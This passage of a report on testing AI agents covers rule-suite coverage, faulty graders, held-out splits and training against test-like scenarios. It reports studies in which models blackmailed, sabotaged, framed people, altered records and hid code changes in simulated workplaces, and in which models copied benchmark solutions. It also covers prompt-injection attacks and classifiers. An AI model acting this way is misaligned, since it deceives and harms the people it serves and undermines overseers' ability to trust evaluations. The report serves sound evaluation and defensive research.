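In the refund example, suppose nine of the 15 remaining cases involve shared names or joint orders, which no rule mentions. In the other six, which involve impostors, the agent did not apply the first rule. Only the nine show that the suite lacks a route. A more careful agent might apply the first rule in all six impostor cases and realise that "check the identity" includes finding out which of two customers with the same name is calling. If that settled four of the nine, five cases would be left and the uncovered rate would fall from 30% to 10%, with no change to the suite.

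The real results show a similar dependence on the agent. Chen and colleagues tested five stronger models on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench:

| Agent | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8% | 46.4% |

In the health environment, GPT-5 had an uncovered rate of 13.4%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers attribute GPT-5's lower rate to its stronger safety training and its ability to extend the rules to cases the rules don't mention. If that is right, much of GPT-4o mini's rate reflected the model's own difficulty in using the rules.

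Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates of the three small models on Agent-SafetyBench, but it completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks there without the rules. It may have avoided some harmful outcomes because it didn't get far enough to cause them.

Some of the remaining failures could also come from ordinary overfitting. The program chose rules because they worked on the benchmark's cases, so we should expect them to work less well on new cases, even from the same routes. The researchers could measure this by writing new cases on the old routes only. The share that remained unsafe would show how much of the uncovered rate is not due to missing routes.

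The paper's novelty analysis addresses the problem more directly. A language model classified each remaining case by how and at what stage of the task the fault arose, and by the detail that distinguished the right action from the wrong one. A case counted as new if no benchmark case had the same combination. In most environments, more than half of the remaining cases were new. The share was about 85% for the drugs environment of AgentHarm, but between 40% and 55% for ToolSafety. If half of the remaining cases are new, an uncovered rate of 60% means about 30% of the generated cases reached failures missing from the benchmark. The classification has the same weakness as other coverage grids, since its designers chose the categories.

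The other checks mostly test whether the rate is stable. With GPT-4.1 as a second judge, the rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% in the email environment and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% in the bank environment, but SafeAudit still beat the plain request in all four environments checked. Reordering the rules typically changed the rate by five to nine percentage points. The main judge is 91.5% accurate by its developers' measure. That is reasonable for GPT-4o mini's high rates, but it makes GPT-5's rate of 6.6% hard to interpret.

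Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on 100 harmless tasks. The rules lowered success by about five points on average, so they did not make agents refuse everything. Widespread refusal would have made dangerous cases look covered, and the uncovered rate would have been too low.

Repeated runs could also lower the rate. The agent gets another attempt at a case with each new rule, and the case drops out after a single safe result. Suppose an agent behaves safely by chance 5% of the time on a case it usually fails. Over the 12 rules for the email environment, 46% of such cases would drop out even if none of the rules helped (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). The true number of failures could be higher than SafeAudit reports, even if fewer of them come from missing routes.

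To help separate the two explanations, the researchers could also write a rule for each remaining failure and test it on new cases of the same kind. If the agent became safe, the benchmark's rules had probably lacked something the agent needed. If it kept failing despite a suitable rule, adding that route to the benchmark would reveal the weakness, but the rule would not fix it.

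## Audits of graders that recognise only the expected solution

Even a suite that covers every route depends on its grader to judge the results correctly. The grader may reject a good result because the agent reached it in an unexpected way (a false failure), or accept a bad one because it checks only for the failure its author expected (a false pass).

### Two graders for the refund agent

Suppose the shop runs 100 attacks across all ten routes. The agent refuses to pay in 60 of them and pays the wrong person in 20. In the other 20, it checks the caller's identity and refunds the card used for the order, so the attacker gets nothing. One grader accepts only refusals, while the other flags refunds made without an identity check, as in the earlier example.

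| What the agent does | Runs | Grader that accepts only refusals | Grader that looks for a skipped check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay | 60 | Pass | Pass |
| Checks identity and refunds the original card | 20 | Fail | Pass |
| Skips the check and pays the wrong person | 5 | Fail | Fail |
| Checks identity and pays the wrong person | 15 | Fail | Pass |
| Reported attack success rate | | 40% | 5% |

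The first grader's rate is double the true rate of 20%, and the second's is a quarter of it. False failures may lead the shop's developers to look for faults that don't exist or train the agent to refuse refunds that customers are owed. But only false passes make the agent look safer than it is, and a shop that trusted the second grader might release an agent that loses money in one attack out of five.

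False passes are harder to notice than false failures, because developers investigate failures and have little reason to reread a pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of AI agents that revive old software, found 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 failed good work and two passed bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The study may have found so few false passes partly because people checked passes less often.

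In tests of dangerous abilities, if a grader rejects a successful hack because the model used an unexpected method, the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

### Coding tests that accept one kind of fix

The best measurements of grader error come from coding tests, where reviewers can run and inspect the rejected work. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, a model reads a problem description and changes the code. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, which come from the change that originally solved the problem. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that one fix works, rather than to accept every working fix.

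The set had already been through one round of quality control. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second, closer look at 138 of them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

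- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, the original fix for a tool called pylint added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. A fix that works perfectly but uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One change to a mathematics library had fixed three bugs. The description mentioned one of them, but the tests checked all three.
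- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

These rates apply only to problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and such problems are more likely to have unfair tests. The flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, but the audit did not cover the 362 problems outside this group. Selecting for failures also made the audit unlikely to find tests that were too lenient.

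Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. They gave two AI judges the description and tests for each task, asked whether every reasonable, correct fix would pass, and flagged the task only if both judges said no. On tasks that earlier evidence had already shown to be overly strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although these tasks were fairly clear cases. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. In one flagged task, the goal is to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0", a value the description doesn't include.

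They then had a Claude model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) from the 30 best agents. All had failed the original tests, and 61% passed the looser ones. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed passed.

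If all the newly accepted patches are correct, the agents' scores should rise by about 7 to 12 percentage points. But Aggarwal and Hu also cite a study that strengthened the tests on the same benchmark and rejected about 20% of the patches the original tests had accepted. The 30 agents solved roughly 75% of the tasks on average, so rejecting that share would lower their average score by about 15 points. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total score, but the verdicts on individual patches remain wrong.

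Strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the expected answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

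### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

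The flaws were mainly of four kinds:

| Flaw | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that the task does not specify | Correct solutions fail |
| The description omits requirements that the tests enforce | Correct solutions fail |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | Solutions that follow it fail |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |

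The last row matters most for red teaming, and the two groups of reviewers disagreed about it more than about any other. Human engineers chose it as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and AI agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may have been worse at spotting missing tests, or the engineers may have been stricter about what a complete test should contain.

The 30% estimate covers the whole public set, unlike the February figures, though it could miss broken tasks that the filter let through. It also makes the benchmark's high scores look odd. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. On those tasks, the models must have benefited from weak tests or matched details they hadn't been given. They may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is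 broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Secure code that fails and insecure code that passes

Tests of secure code combine both errors. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, the October 2026 study, gave a model explicit security requirements. With them, the share of tasks that passed every security test on the DualGauge benchmark rose from 44% to 78%. The share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%, partly because of the stricter code described earlier.

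A second benchmark, BaxBench, gives clearer examples because it runs each program and attacks it. With the requirements, the model failed six tasks that it had solved without them. Two of the failures came from ordinary programming errors. In the other four, the program was stricter than the test's author had expected. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a five-character password. Another would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied.

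Some of these refusals also prevented the security tests from running. In one task, the test logs in with an extra piece of information that the specification does not list. The stricter program rejected the login, so a security test that began with the same login ended without a result. Across the 28 tasks, the number with no security verdict rose from five to ten:

| | Without requirements | With requirements |
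|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 9 | 3 |
| All attacks failed | 14 | 15 |
| No verdict | 5 | 10 |

Among the programs with a verdict, the share that an attacker could break fell from 39% to 17%. But if every program without a verdict was vulnerable, the number of vulnerable programs would have fallen only from 14 to 13. This worst case is unlikely, since a program that rejects unexpected input is probably not easier to attack. Still, leaving unfinished runs out of a suite's success rate can make its results look more conclusive than they are.

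The study also found a plain false pass. A DualGauge task asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, and a security test gave it an enormous input to see whether it limited its own work. One program had no limit and ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds. An AI judge passed it anyway. (The author of the study decided what had caused each failure, after seeing the results, and had also written the security requirements.)

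### Why blocking one attack is not enough

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, argue that tests of attack and defence need different evidence. One working attack proves that a program has a weakness, but blocking that attack does not prove that the weakness is gone, because other versions of the attack may still work. The patch may also protect the program by disabling the feature, so that users can no longer use it.

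Measurements from software repair support the argument. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents that repair C and C++ programs. The usual grader replays the one input known to crash the program, and the top three agents passed this check on more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried several related inputs, the figure dropped to between 75% and 82%, and when they also required the program to keep working normally, it dropped to about half. Averaged over all agents, the single-input check inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

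*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) had one AI agent repair 101 known vulnerabilities while another attacked the patches. In 41% of runs, the patch blocked the original attack, but the attacker found another that exploited the same weakness. Human developers make this mistake too. In 2016, the maintainers of a widely used Java library released a fix that stopped the reported attack but left a variant open until 2025.

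Stricter tests can also reject good patches, however. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found that more than 40% of AI-written patches that passed the basic checks failed the tests developers had added with their own fixes. In one case, the patch stopped a crash in the PHP language by returning an error, while the developers' fix returned the list of numbers the user had asked for. The developers' test correctly rejected that patch. But Yu and colleagues say that such tests can also encode the developers' preferred strategy or coding conventions, the flaw OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Some of the patches that failed may therefore be good fixes that the developers didn't expect.

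*CWE-bench* tries to limit both the acceptance of incomplete patches and the rejection of sound ones. A patch passes only if it blocks the benchmark's attacks and leaves the program's existing functions intact. While developing the graders, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues asked panels of AI judges whether each patch would also stop variants of the attack. People reviewed the cases where the judges and the grader disagreed. If the grader accepted an incomplete patch, the researchers added attacks to catch it. If it rejected a sound one, they replaced checks of the code's structure with checks of its behaviour. The added attacks still cover only the variants that the researchers or the judges identified.

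For the refund agent, the equivalent mistake is to replay the impostor's original message after a repair and declare the impostor route closed.

### Hacking challenges solved without hacking

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player attacks a computer system to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The grader checks only whether the flag is correct, so a correct flag passes however the player obtained it. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the downside of accepting any route in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* They gave 240 challenges from four benchmarks to six models and used AI judges to trace where each flag had come from. People reviewed the cases in which a flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

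| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning, which a person verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| It found the flag in the open | 151 | 14.3% |
| It remembered the solution or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| It guessed, the flag leaked from the test set-up, or the source was unclear | 3 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,056 | 100% |

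About one flag in six had no support from an attack or a verified derivation. Most of these came from challenges that left the flag exposed, rather than from models that had memorised the answers. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. These false passes make models look better at hacking, and so more dangerous, than the evidence justifies.

Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking. But this rule also rejects the 115 answers that models had worked out legitimately. In one challenge, all six models derived the flag by reasoning, so the rule would count six valid solutions as failures. Whether such answers deserve credit depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure attacks or problem-solving, which its designers need to decide before anyone runs it.

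### Grading the outcome

A shop could avoid both errors in the first table by checking whether each payment went to the person owed the money. This is outcome-based grading, which judges the result the agent produced rather than the steps it took. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends it because agents often find valid approaches that test designers did not anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

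Anthropic's guide includes a sample grader for a support agent handling a refund. It requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100, a confirmation message and a record that the refund went through. The example is meant to illustrate types of check, and its customer is frustrated, not dishonest. If the shop used this grader unchanged on attacks, an agent could meet every requirement and still pay the wrong person, while one that rightly refused would fail.

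Outcome-based graders can easily define acceptable outcomes too narrowly. On CORE-Bench, a grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer began 96.124991. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work with. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that graders had failed. In OSWorld, a benchmark that inspects the computer's state after a task, 14.0% of the failed runs had reached a valid solution that the grader did not recognise.

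An outcome check can also be too loose. *Veritas* (2026) describes an official grader that accepted a solution that replaced patients' survival times with random numbers. Some harms also don't change the final records. If the refund agent reads a customer's address to a stranger, the payment database looks no different.

The steps sometimes matter too. An agent that pays the right person without checking who is calling got the right result by luck, and it might pay an impostor next time. The shop should keep a check on any step that is dangerous in itself to skip, as the fictional bank's voice-agent test did for caller verification.

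The shop can test the grader before relying on it. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, required its graders to accept a reference solution, accept alternative valid solutions where they existed, and reject defective ones. The task authors labelled these examples before running the grader, and a second person checked the labels. The graders accepted all 85 alternatives and rejected all 21 defective submissions listed in one part of the audit, but those 21 submissions were empty and therefore easy to reject. The shop would learn more from runs that look correct up to the last step, such as a polite, fully verified refund that goes to another customer with the same name.

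*Back to Basics* (2026) used near misses of this kind to compare two graders for web tasks, one a program that inspects the final state and the other an AI judge. Each wrongly accepted 6 of 182 near misses, or 3.3%. The graders also disagreed about some of the agents' real runs, and a person reviewed a sample of these. The reviewer sided with the judge in 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the program in 19 of the 24 that only the program had passed. In most of the reviewed disagreements, then, one grader had failed a run that should have passed. Running both graders and sending disagreements to a person would correct many of these errors, but it would not catch a harmful run that both graders pass.

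### Reading what the agent did

Finding that kind of error requires reading the traces, the full records of what an agent did. Milner and colleagues tried a quicker method that searched for suspicious words in the command that had produced each flag. It matched 28.2% of the flags that came from real attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. The same command can be honest analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

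Careful review takes a lot of work. The audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews for 138 problems, and the human part of the SWE-bench Pro audit took 1,430 for 286 problems. Anthropic recommends reading traces regularly but warns that this is slow and that results vary between reviewers and as reviewers tire.

Using AI reviewers reduces the cost, but they may just agree with the grade they are supposed to check. *TeamBench* (2026) had three AI judges label 285 runs as passes or failures. When the judges could see the original grader's verdict, their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.74, which is high. Without it, kappa fell to 0.07, barely better than chance, so most of the earlier agreement had come from the verdict. Milner and colleagues hid the verdicts when security researchers rechecked 92 of their runs. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and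 86.7% of the cases in which the system had found no attack.

Which traces a team reads matters as much as who reviews them. A team that reads only failures will correct its false failures, which raises the agent's score, but it will miss false passes. To find those, it has to read a random sample of passes. If 2% of passes are false, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

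## Tests on authors and routes kept out of development

A good grader measures how well the agent did on the cases in the suite. To learn whether a repair works beyond those cases, developers need held-out cases, which nobody who builds, trains or tunes the system has seen. How they choose which cases to hold out determines what the test can detect.

### Why a random split fails

Machine learning practitioners usually set aside a random fifth or tenth of the data. If the shop holds out 20 of its 100 refund cases this way, the developers will still see cases from every family, because each family has 25. The repaired agent will pass all 20 held-out cases and still fail on the other six routes. Even if every family had only two cases, the developers would see the other case in the family for about four in five of the held-out cases.

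Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured the effect on a small classifier that labels prompts as attacks or harmless, using 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. With a random split, the classifier labeled 100% of the test prompts correctly. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66%, since about two thirds of the prompts in that test were attacks.

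The prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts in the random split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Every type of attack in that split's test set also appeared in training. When whole types were held out of training, the classifier caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into parts, but only 18.2% of attacks that disguised the text. The training almost covered the first type but not the second, a difference that the 75.5% average doesn't show.

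Fomin found in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) that combining datasets from many sources does not solve the problem if each source appears in both the training and test sets. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For probes on one Llama model, AUC was 0.996 when the prompts were split at random. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

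Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often classify a prompt by recognising its source. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. There was also a gap of 12.5 points on a group of datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, so the one-sided datasets were not the only cause. Standard corrections, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

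### Splits by author, route and time

Leaving out a dataset is close to leaving out an author, because most of the datasets come from different teams. But datasets also differ in format, date and type of attack. A red team that records who wrote each case, when, and for which route can separate these differences.

| Split | What developers never see | What extra failures suggest | What the split can miss |
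|---|---|---|---|
| By author | All cases by certain authors | The system depends on the other authors' wording or favourite routes | Routes that every author overlooks |
| By route | All cases on certain routes | Repairs work only on the routes that developers saw | Routes that nobody has listed |
| By time | All cases written after a certain date | The system depends on old or leaked cases, or attacks have changed | Routes that new authors overlook too |

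A route split can distinguish the two refund agents that scored the same on the original suite. Suppose the developers repair the agent using three of the four familiar routes and test it on the fourth, holding out each route in turn. The agent will fail all four tests if they patch each route separately, but pass them all if they make it compare every payee with the order record. Strictly, this tests the developers' repair method, because the final agent will probably include repairs based on all four routes.

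Four routes are a small sample, however many cases each has. Even if they were chosen at random from all routes, passing all four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method of repair that works on only 47% of new routes (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Showing at the same confidence that it works on at least 90% would take 29 routes without a failure. The familiar routes are also not a random sample. All four involve someone who has no right to the refund and lies or applies pressure to get it, whereas a customer with the same name as the account holder may be honest.

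A time split needs only dates and helps guard against leaks. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the models in their experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so they could not have learned about them from pretraining data. New cases can also reveal problems that old ones no longer show. After Claude models had improved on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces in a follow-up and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. But these scenarios differ from the blackmail tests in kind as well as date, so the failures could come from new routes, new hazards or both.

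All three splits work only while the held-out cases stay hidden from developers. Once developers fix a failure on a held-out case, that case becomes part of the visible set, and they need a new held-out case to test whether the fix generalises.

### Authors the model has not seen

The author split goes back to *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), a paper on tests of language understanding. Geva and colleagues worried that, because a few paid workers wrote most of the questions in popular datasets, a model could learn those workers' habits and score higher on tests written by the same workers.

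They first tested whether such habits helped a model answer questions and whether the model could detect them. Giving BERT, an older, small language model, the identity of each question's writer raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the gain on one of the three datasets could have been chance. The model could also often identify prolific writers from the text alone. One worker had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and the model identified that worker's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

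Geva and colleagues then trained the model without certain authors and tested it on those authors' questions. They compared the result with a random split of the same size. The table shows the range across five groups of five authors:

| Dataset | Questions | Authors | Change in accuracy on unseen authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
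| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Only OpenBookQA showed a drop for every group. The mixed results for CommonsenseQA are partly noise, because each group had written fewer than 1% of the questions and results varied by 7 to 11 points between repeated runs. When the researchers held out one prolific author at a time, accuracy fell in about half of the cases on all three datasets and rose in the rest.

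An author's questions can also be unusually hard or easy, which would change accuracy even if the model had not learned any author's habits. So in a second test, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of one author's questions into the training set and removed the same number of other questions to keep its size constant. A few examples should quickly raise accuracy on the author's remaining questions if the model had been unfamiliar with the author, but make little difference if the questions were simply hard.

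It rose by 10 to 20 points for the five most prolific authors on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences on MNLI. MNLI also had far more questions, and its most prolific authors had written smaller shares of them.

A red team can borrow this test by giving the developers a few of a new author's cases, letting them make repairs, and then running the author's remaining cases. A sharp fall in failures suggests that the problem was unfamiliarity, but it does not show that the system has learned the right lesson, as a similar experiment by Akhi illustrates. Adding 24 examples of two withheld attack types raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those types and harmless prompts. Neither a larger training set without those types nor a larger model had a comparable effect.

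The improvement carried over to attacks built from new templates. But when Akhi tried harmless prompts containing disguised text, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had apparently learned that disguised text means an attack, because its training data contained no harmless examples. A suite containing only attacks would not have revealed this. Similarly, a refund agent could pass every held-out attack by refusing everyone who writes on behalf of a relative.

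### Correcting the held-out gap

Outside the laboratory, developers often have only two sets of cases and a finished system. The held-out gap is then the simplest measure:

held-out gap = failure rate on held-out cases − failure rate on visible cases

Suppose a tuned agent fails 2% of the visible cases and 18% of the held-out ones, a gap of 16 points. The held-out cases may just be harder. To estimate how much harder, the developers can run a reference system that nobody has tuned on either set:

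| System | Visible cases | Held-out cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned agent | 2% | 18% | 16 points |
| Reference | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Corrected gap | | | 12 points |

The reference fails 4 points more often on the held-out cases than on the visible ones, so the other 12 points of the gap suggest overfitting. If the reference is the same agent before tuning, the result also means that tuning removed 18 points of failures on the visible cases but only 6 on the held-out ones, so two thirds of the improvement did not carry over.

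The subtraction assumes that extra difficulty adds the same number of points to both systems' failure rates, but it might instead multiply those rates by the same factor. The reference fails the held-out cases 1.2 times as often as the visible ones, so under the second assumption a tuned agent with no overfitting would fail 2.4% of the held-out cases. That would leave 15.6 points to explain instead of 12. Most of the gap remains under either assumption, but the choice could matter more with less extreme numbers.

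The reference must also be neutral between the two sets. Developers often fill the visible set with attacks that succeeded against an earlier version of their system. That version fails all the visible cases by construction, so using it as the reference would greatly exaggerate the overfitting. A system from another company avoids this problem but may have been trained on public cases that resemble one of the sets. Running several references would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

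Both sets must test the same hazard, and the grader must be equally accurate on each. A grader that misses harm on the held-out routes makes the measured gap too small.

The corrected gap combines four uncertain rates. If those rates are independent and each set has 100 independent cases, the 95% interval around a 12-point gap runs from about −2 to 26 points. With 400 cases in each set, it runs from 5 to 19. Running both systems on the same cases can narrow the interval if they tend to fail the same ones, while families of related cases widen it.

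Akhi's results provide a real example of the correction, and of how it can go wrong. A published classifier from the company ProtectAI, which had not trained on this dataset, can serve as the reference. These are the shares of attacks that each classifier missed:

| Classifier | Types of attack in Akhi's training data | Withheld types | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi's | 0% | 55% | 55 points |
| ProtectAI's | 20% | 0.4% | −20 points |

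The withheld types were easier for the reference classifier to detect, so correcting for this raises the gap from 55 to 75 points. But Akhi suggests that the reference, ProtectAI's classifier, had trained on a broader range of attack types. If so, it was not neutral, and 75 is too high. The comparison still shows that the withheld attacks were not inherently hard to detect.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

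Developers can make a similar comparison for AI-written code by showing a model some tests and hiding others. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, had five models write small Python programs for 31 security-sensitive tasks. Each task had visible and hidden tests of both function and security. The researchers divided the tests by type of behaviour or attack, so the hidden tests did not just repeat the visible ones with different numbers.

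Some models received only the task description, and others also saw the visible tests from the start. In two further conditions, a program that failed visible tests went back to the model for up to two revisions, with either the raw error messages or a short selection. Each condition produced 465 programs:

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Passed everything |
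|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) | 201 |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) | 316 |
| Description, then raw errors | 360 | 49 (13.6%) | 311 |
| Description, then selected errors | 360 | 50 (13.9%) | 310 |

Using the visible tests in development made passing them a less reliable sign that a program was correct, but it also produced over 50% more programs that passed every test. So a wider held-out gap does not by itself mean that the tuning did harm. Developers should also check the held-out failure rate, which can fall while the gap grows.

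The first row is a rough baseline because those models had seen no tests. The rates in the other conditions are 8 to 13 points higher than its 5.6%, but some of that difference probably comes from harder tasks. Models that saw the tests also passed on harder tasks, while those that didn't may have passed mainly on easy ones, where a program that passes the visible tests is likely to be sound. The counts also pool different models and benchmarks, and with only 31 tasks, none of the study's comparisons between conditions was statistically significant.

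More rounds of revision would not have helped the programs that failed only hidden tests. In one condition, all 55 programs from one model passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so none were revised, although some failed hidden tests. Liang and colleagues recommend using a wider variety of tests before adding more rounds.

### Training on scenarios like the test

The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues with blackmail, sabotage and framing allow a similar comparison for Claude's behaviour. These are the sets of examples on which they trained Claude Sonnet 4, with the average rate of misconduct on the three tests:

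| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, better-reasoned answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations were the only one of these sets that also helped on the broader, held-out assessment. The model trained on them had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour there, ahead of models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

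For the test-like scenarios, the reference is Sonnet 4 before training. Misconduct fell by about 20 points on the tests but did not fall on the assessment, so little or none of the improvement carried over. The two measures use different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

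It is less clear why the advice conversations worked better. They were less like the tests, but they also differed in other ways. A user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, the model gave advice instead of acting through tools, and the set was much smaller. Claude had also rewritten every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the advice conversations left misconduct at 19%, hardly better than no training. So being unlike the tests was not enough, and the quality of the answers may explain much of the advantage.

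The researchers could separate these causes by applying the same rewriting to equal amounts of both kinds of data and comparing the held-out results. They did repeat some of the measurements with 8,000 conversations in every set and got similar results, which makes set size a less likely explanation.

Other training data that did not resemble the tests also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

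Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. In situations very different from its training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

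### Training on attacks that cluster

Narrow training may even make a system more vulnerable to routes it has not seen. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result in which training a model on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The result comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained a small Qwen model to resist prompt injection, using a set of fixed attacks plus new ones from an automated attacker. The attacker earned a reward for success and, as such attackers often do, kept returning to what worked. The original paper gives a more mixed picture than the citation:

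| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, the unseen family in the citation | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attack success, average of five unseen families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, an attacker that adapts to the model | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The 25.7% is from the model before any of this training. The trained model had learned from the fixed attacks as well as the clustered ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clustered attacks. The rise is 21 more successes in 420 cases, about 1.6 standard errors if the cases were independent, so chance could explain it.

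The average attack success rate across the five "unseen" families fell by 13.7 points after training, but that figure may be too favourable. Two of the five families were the templates around which the training attacks clustered. Before training, attacks from those two families succeeded 27.4% and 41.9% of the time, so stopping them completely would have lowered the five-family average by 13.9 points. The model could therefore have shown no improvement on the other three families. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks, and an agent that does less may also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions.

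The experiment supports the modest conclusion that training on clustered attacks can leave some unseen routes as open as before. Testing whether it opens them further would require repeated training runs, a comparison with the fixed attacks alone, and test families that do not resemble the training attacks.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for new strategies. Over five rounds, attack success on one held-out family fell from 50% to 20% with the extra reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The large drop overstates the benefit, because the run with the reward started from a much weaker position and the two runs ended only five points apart.

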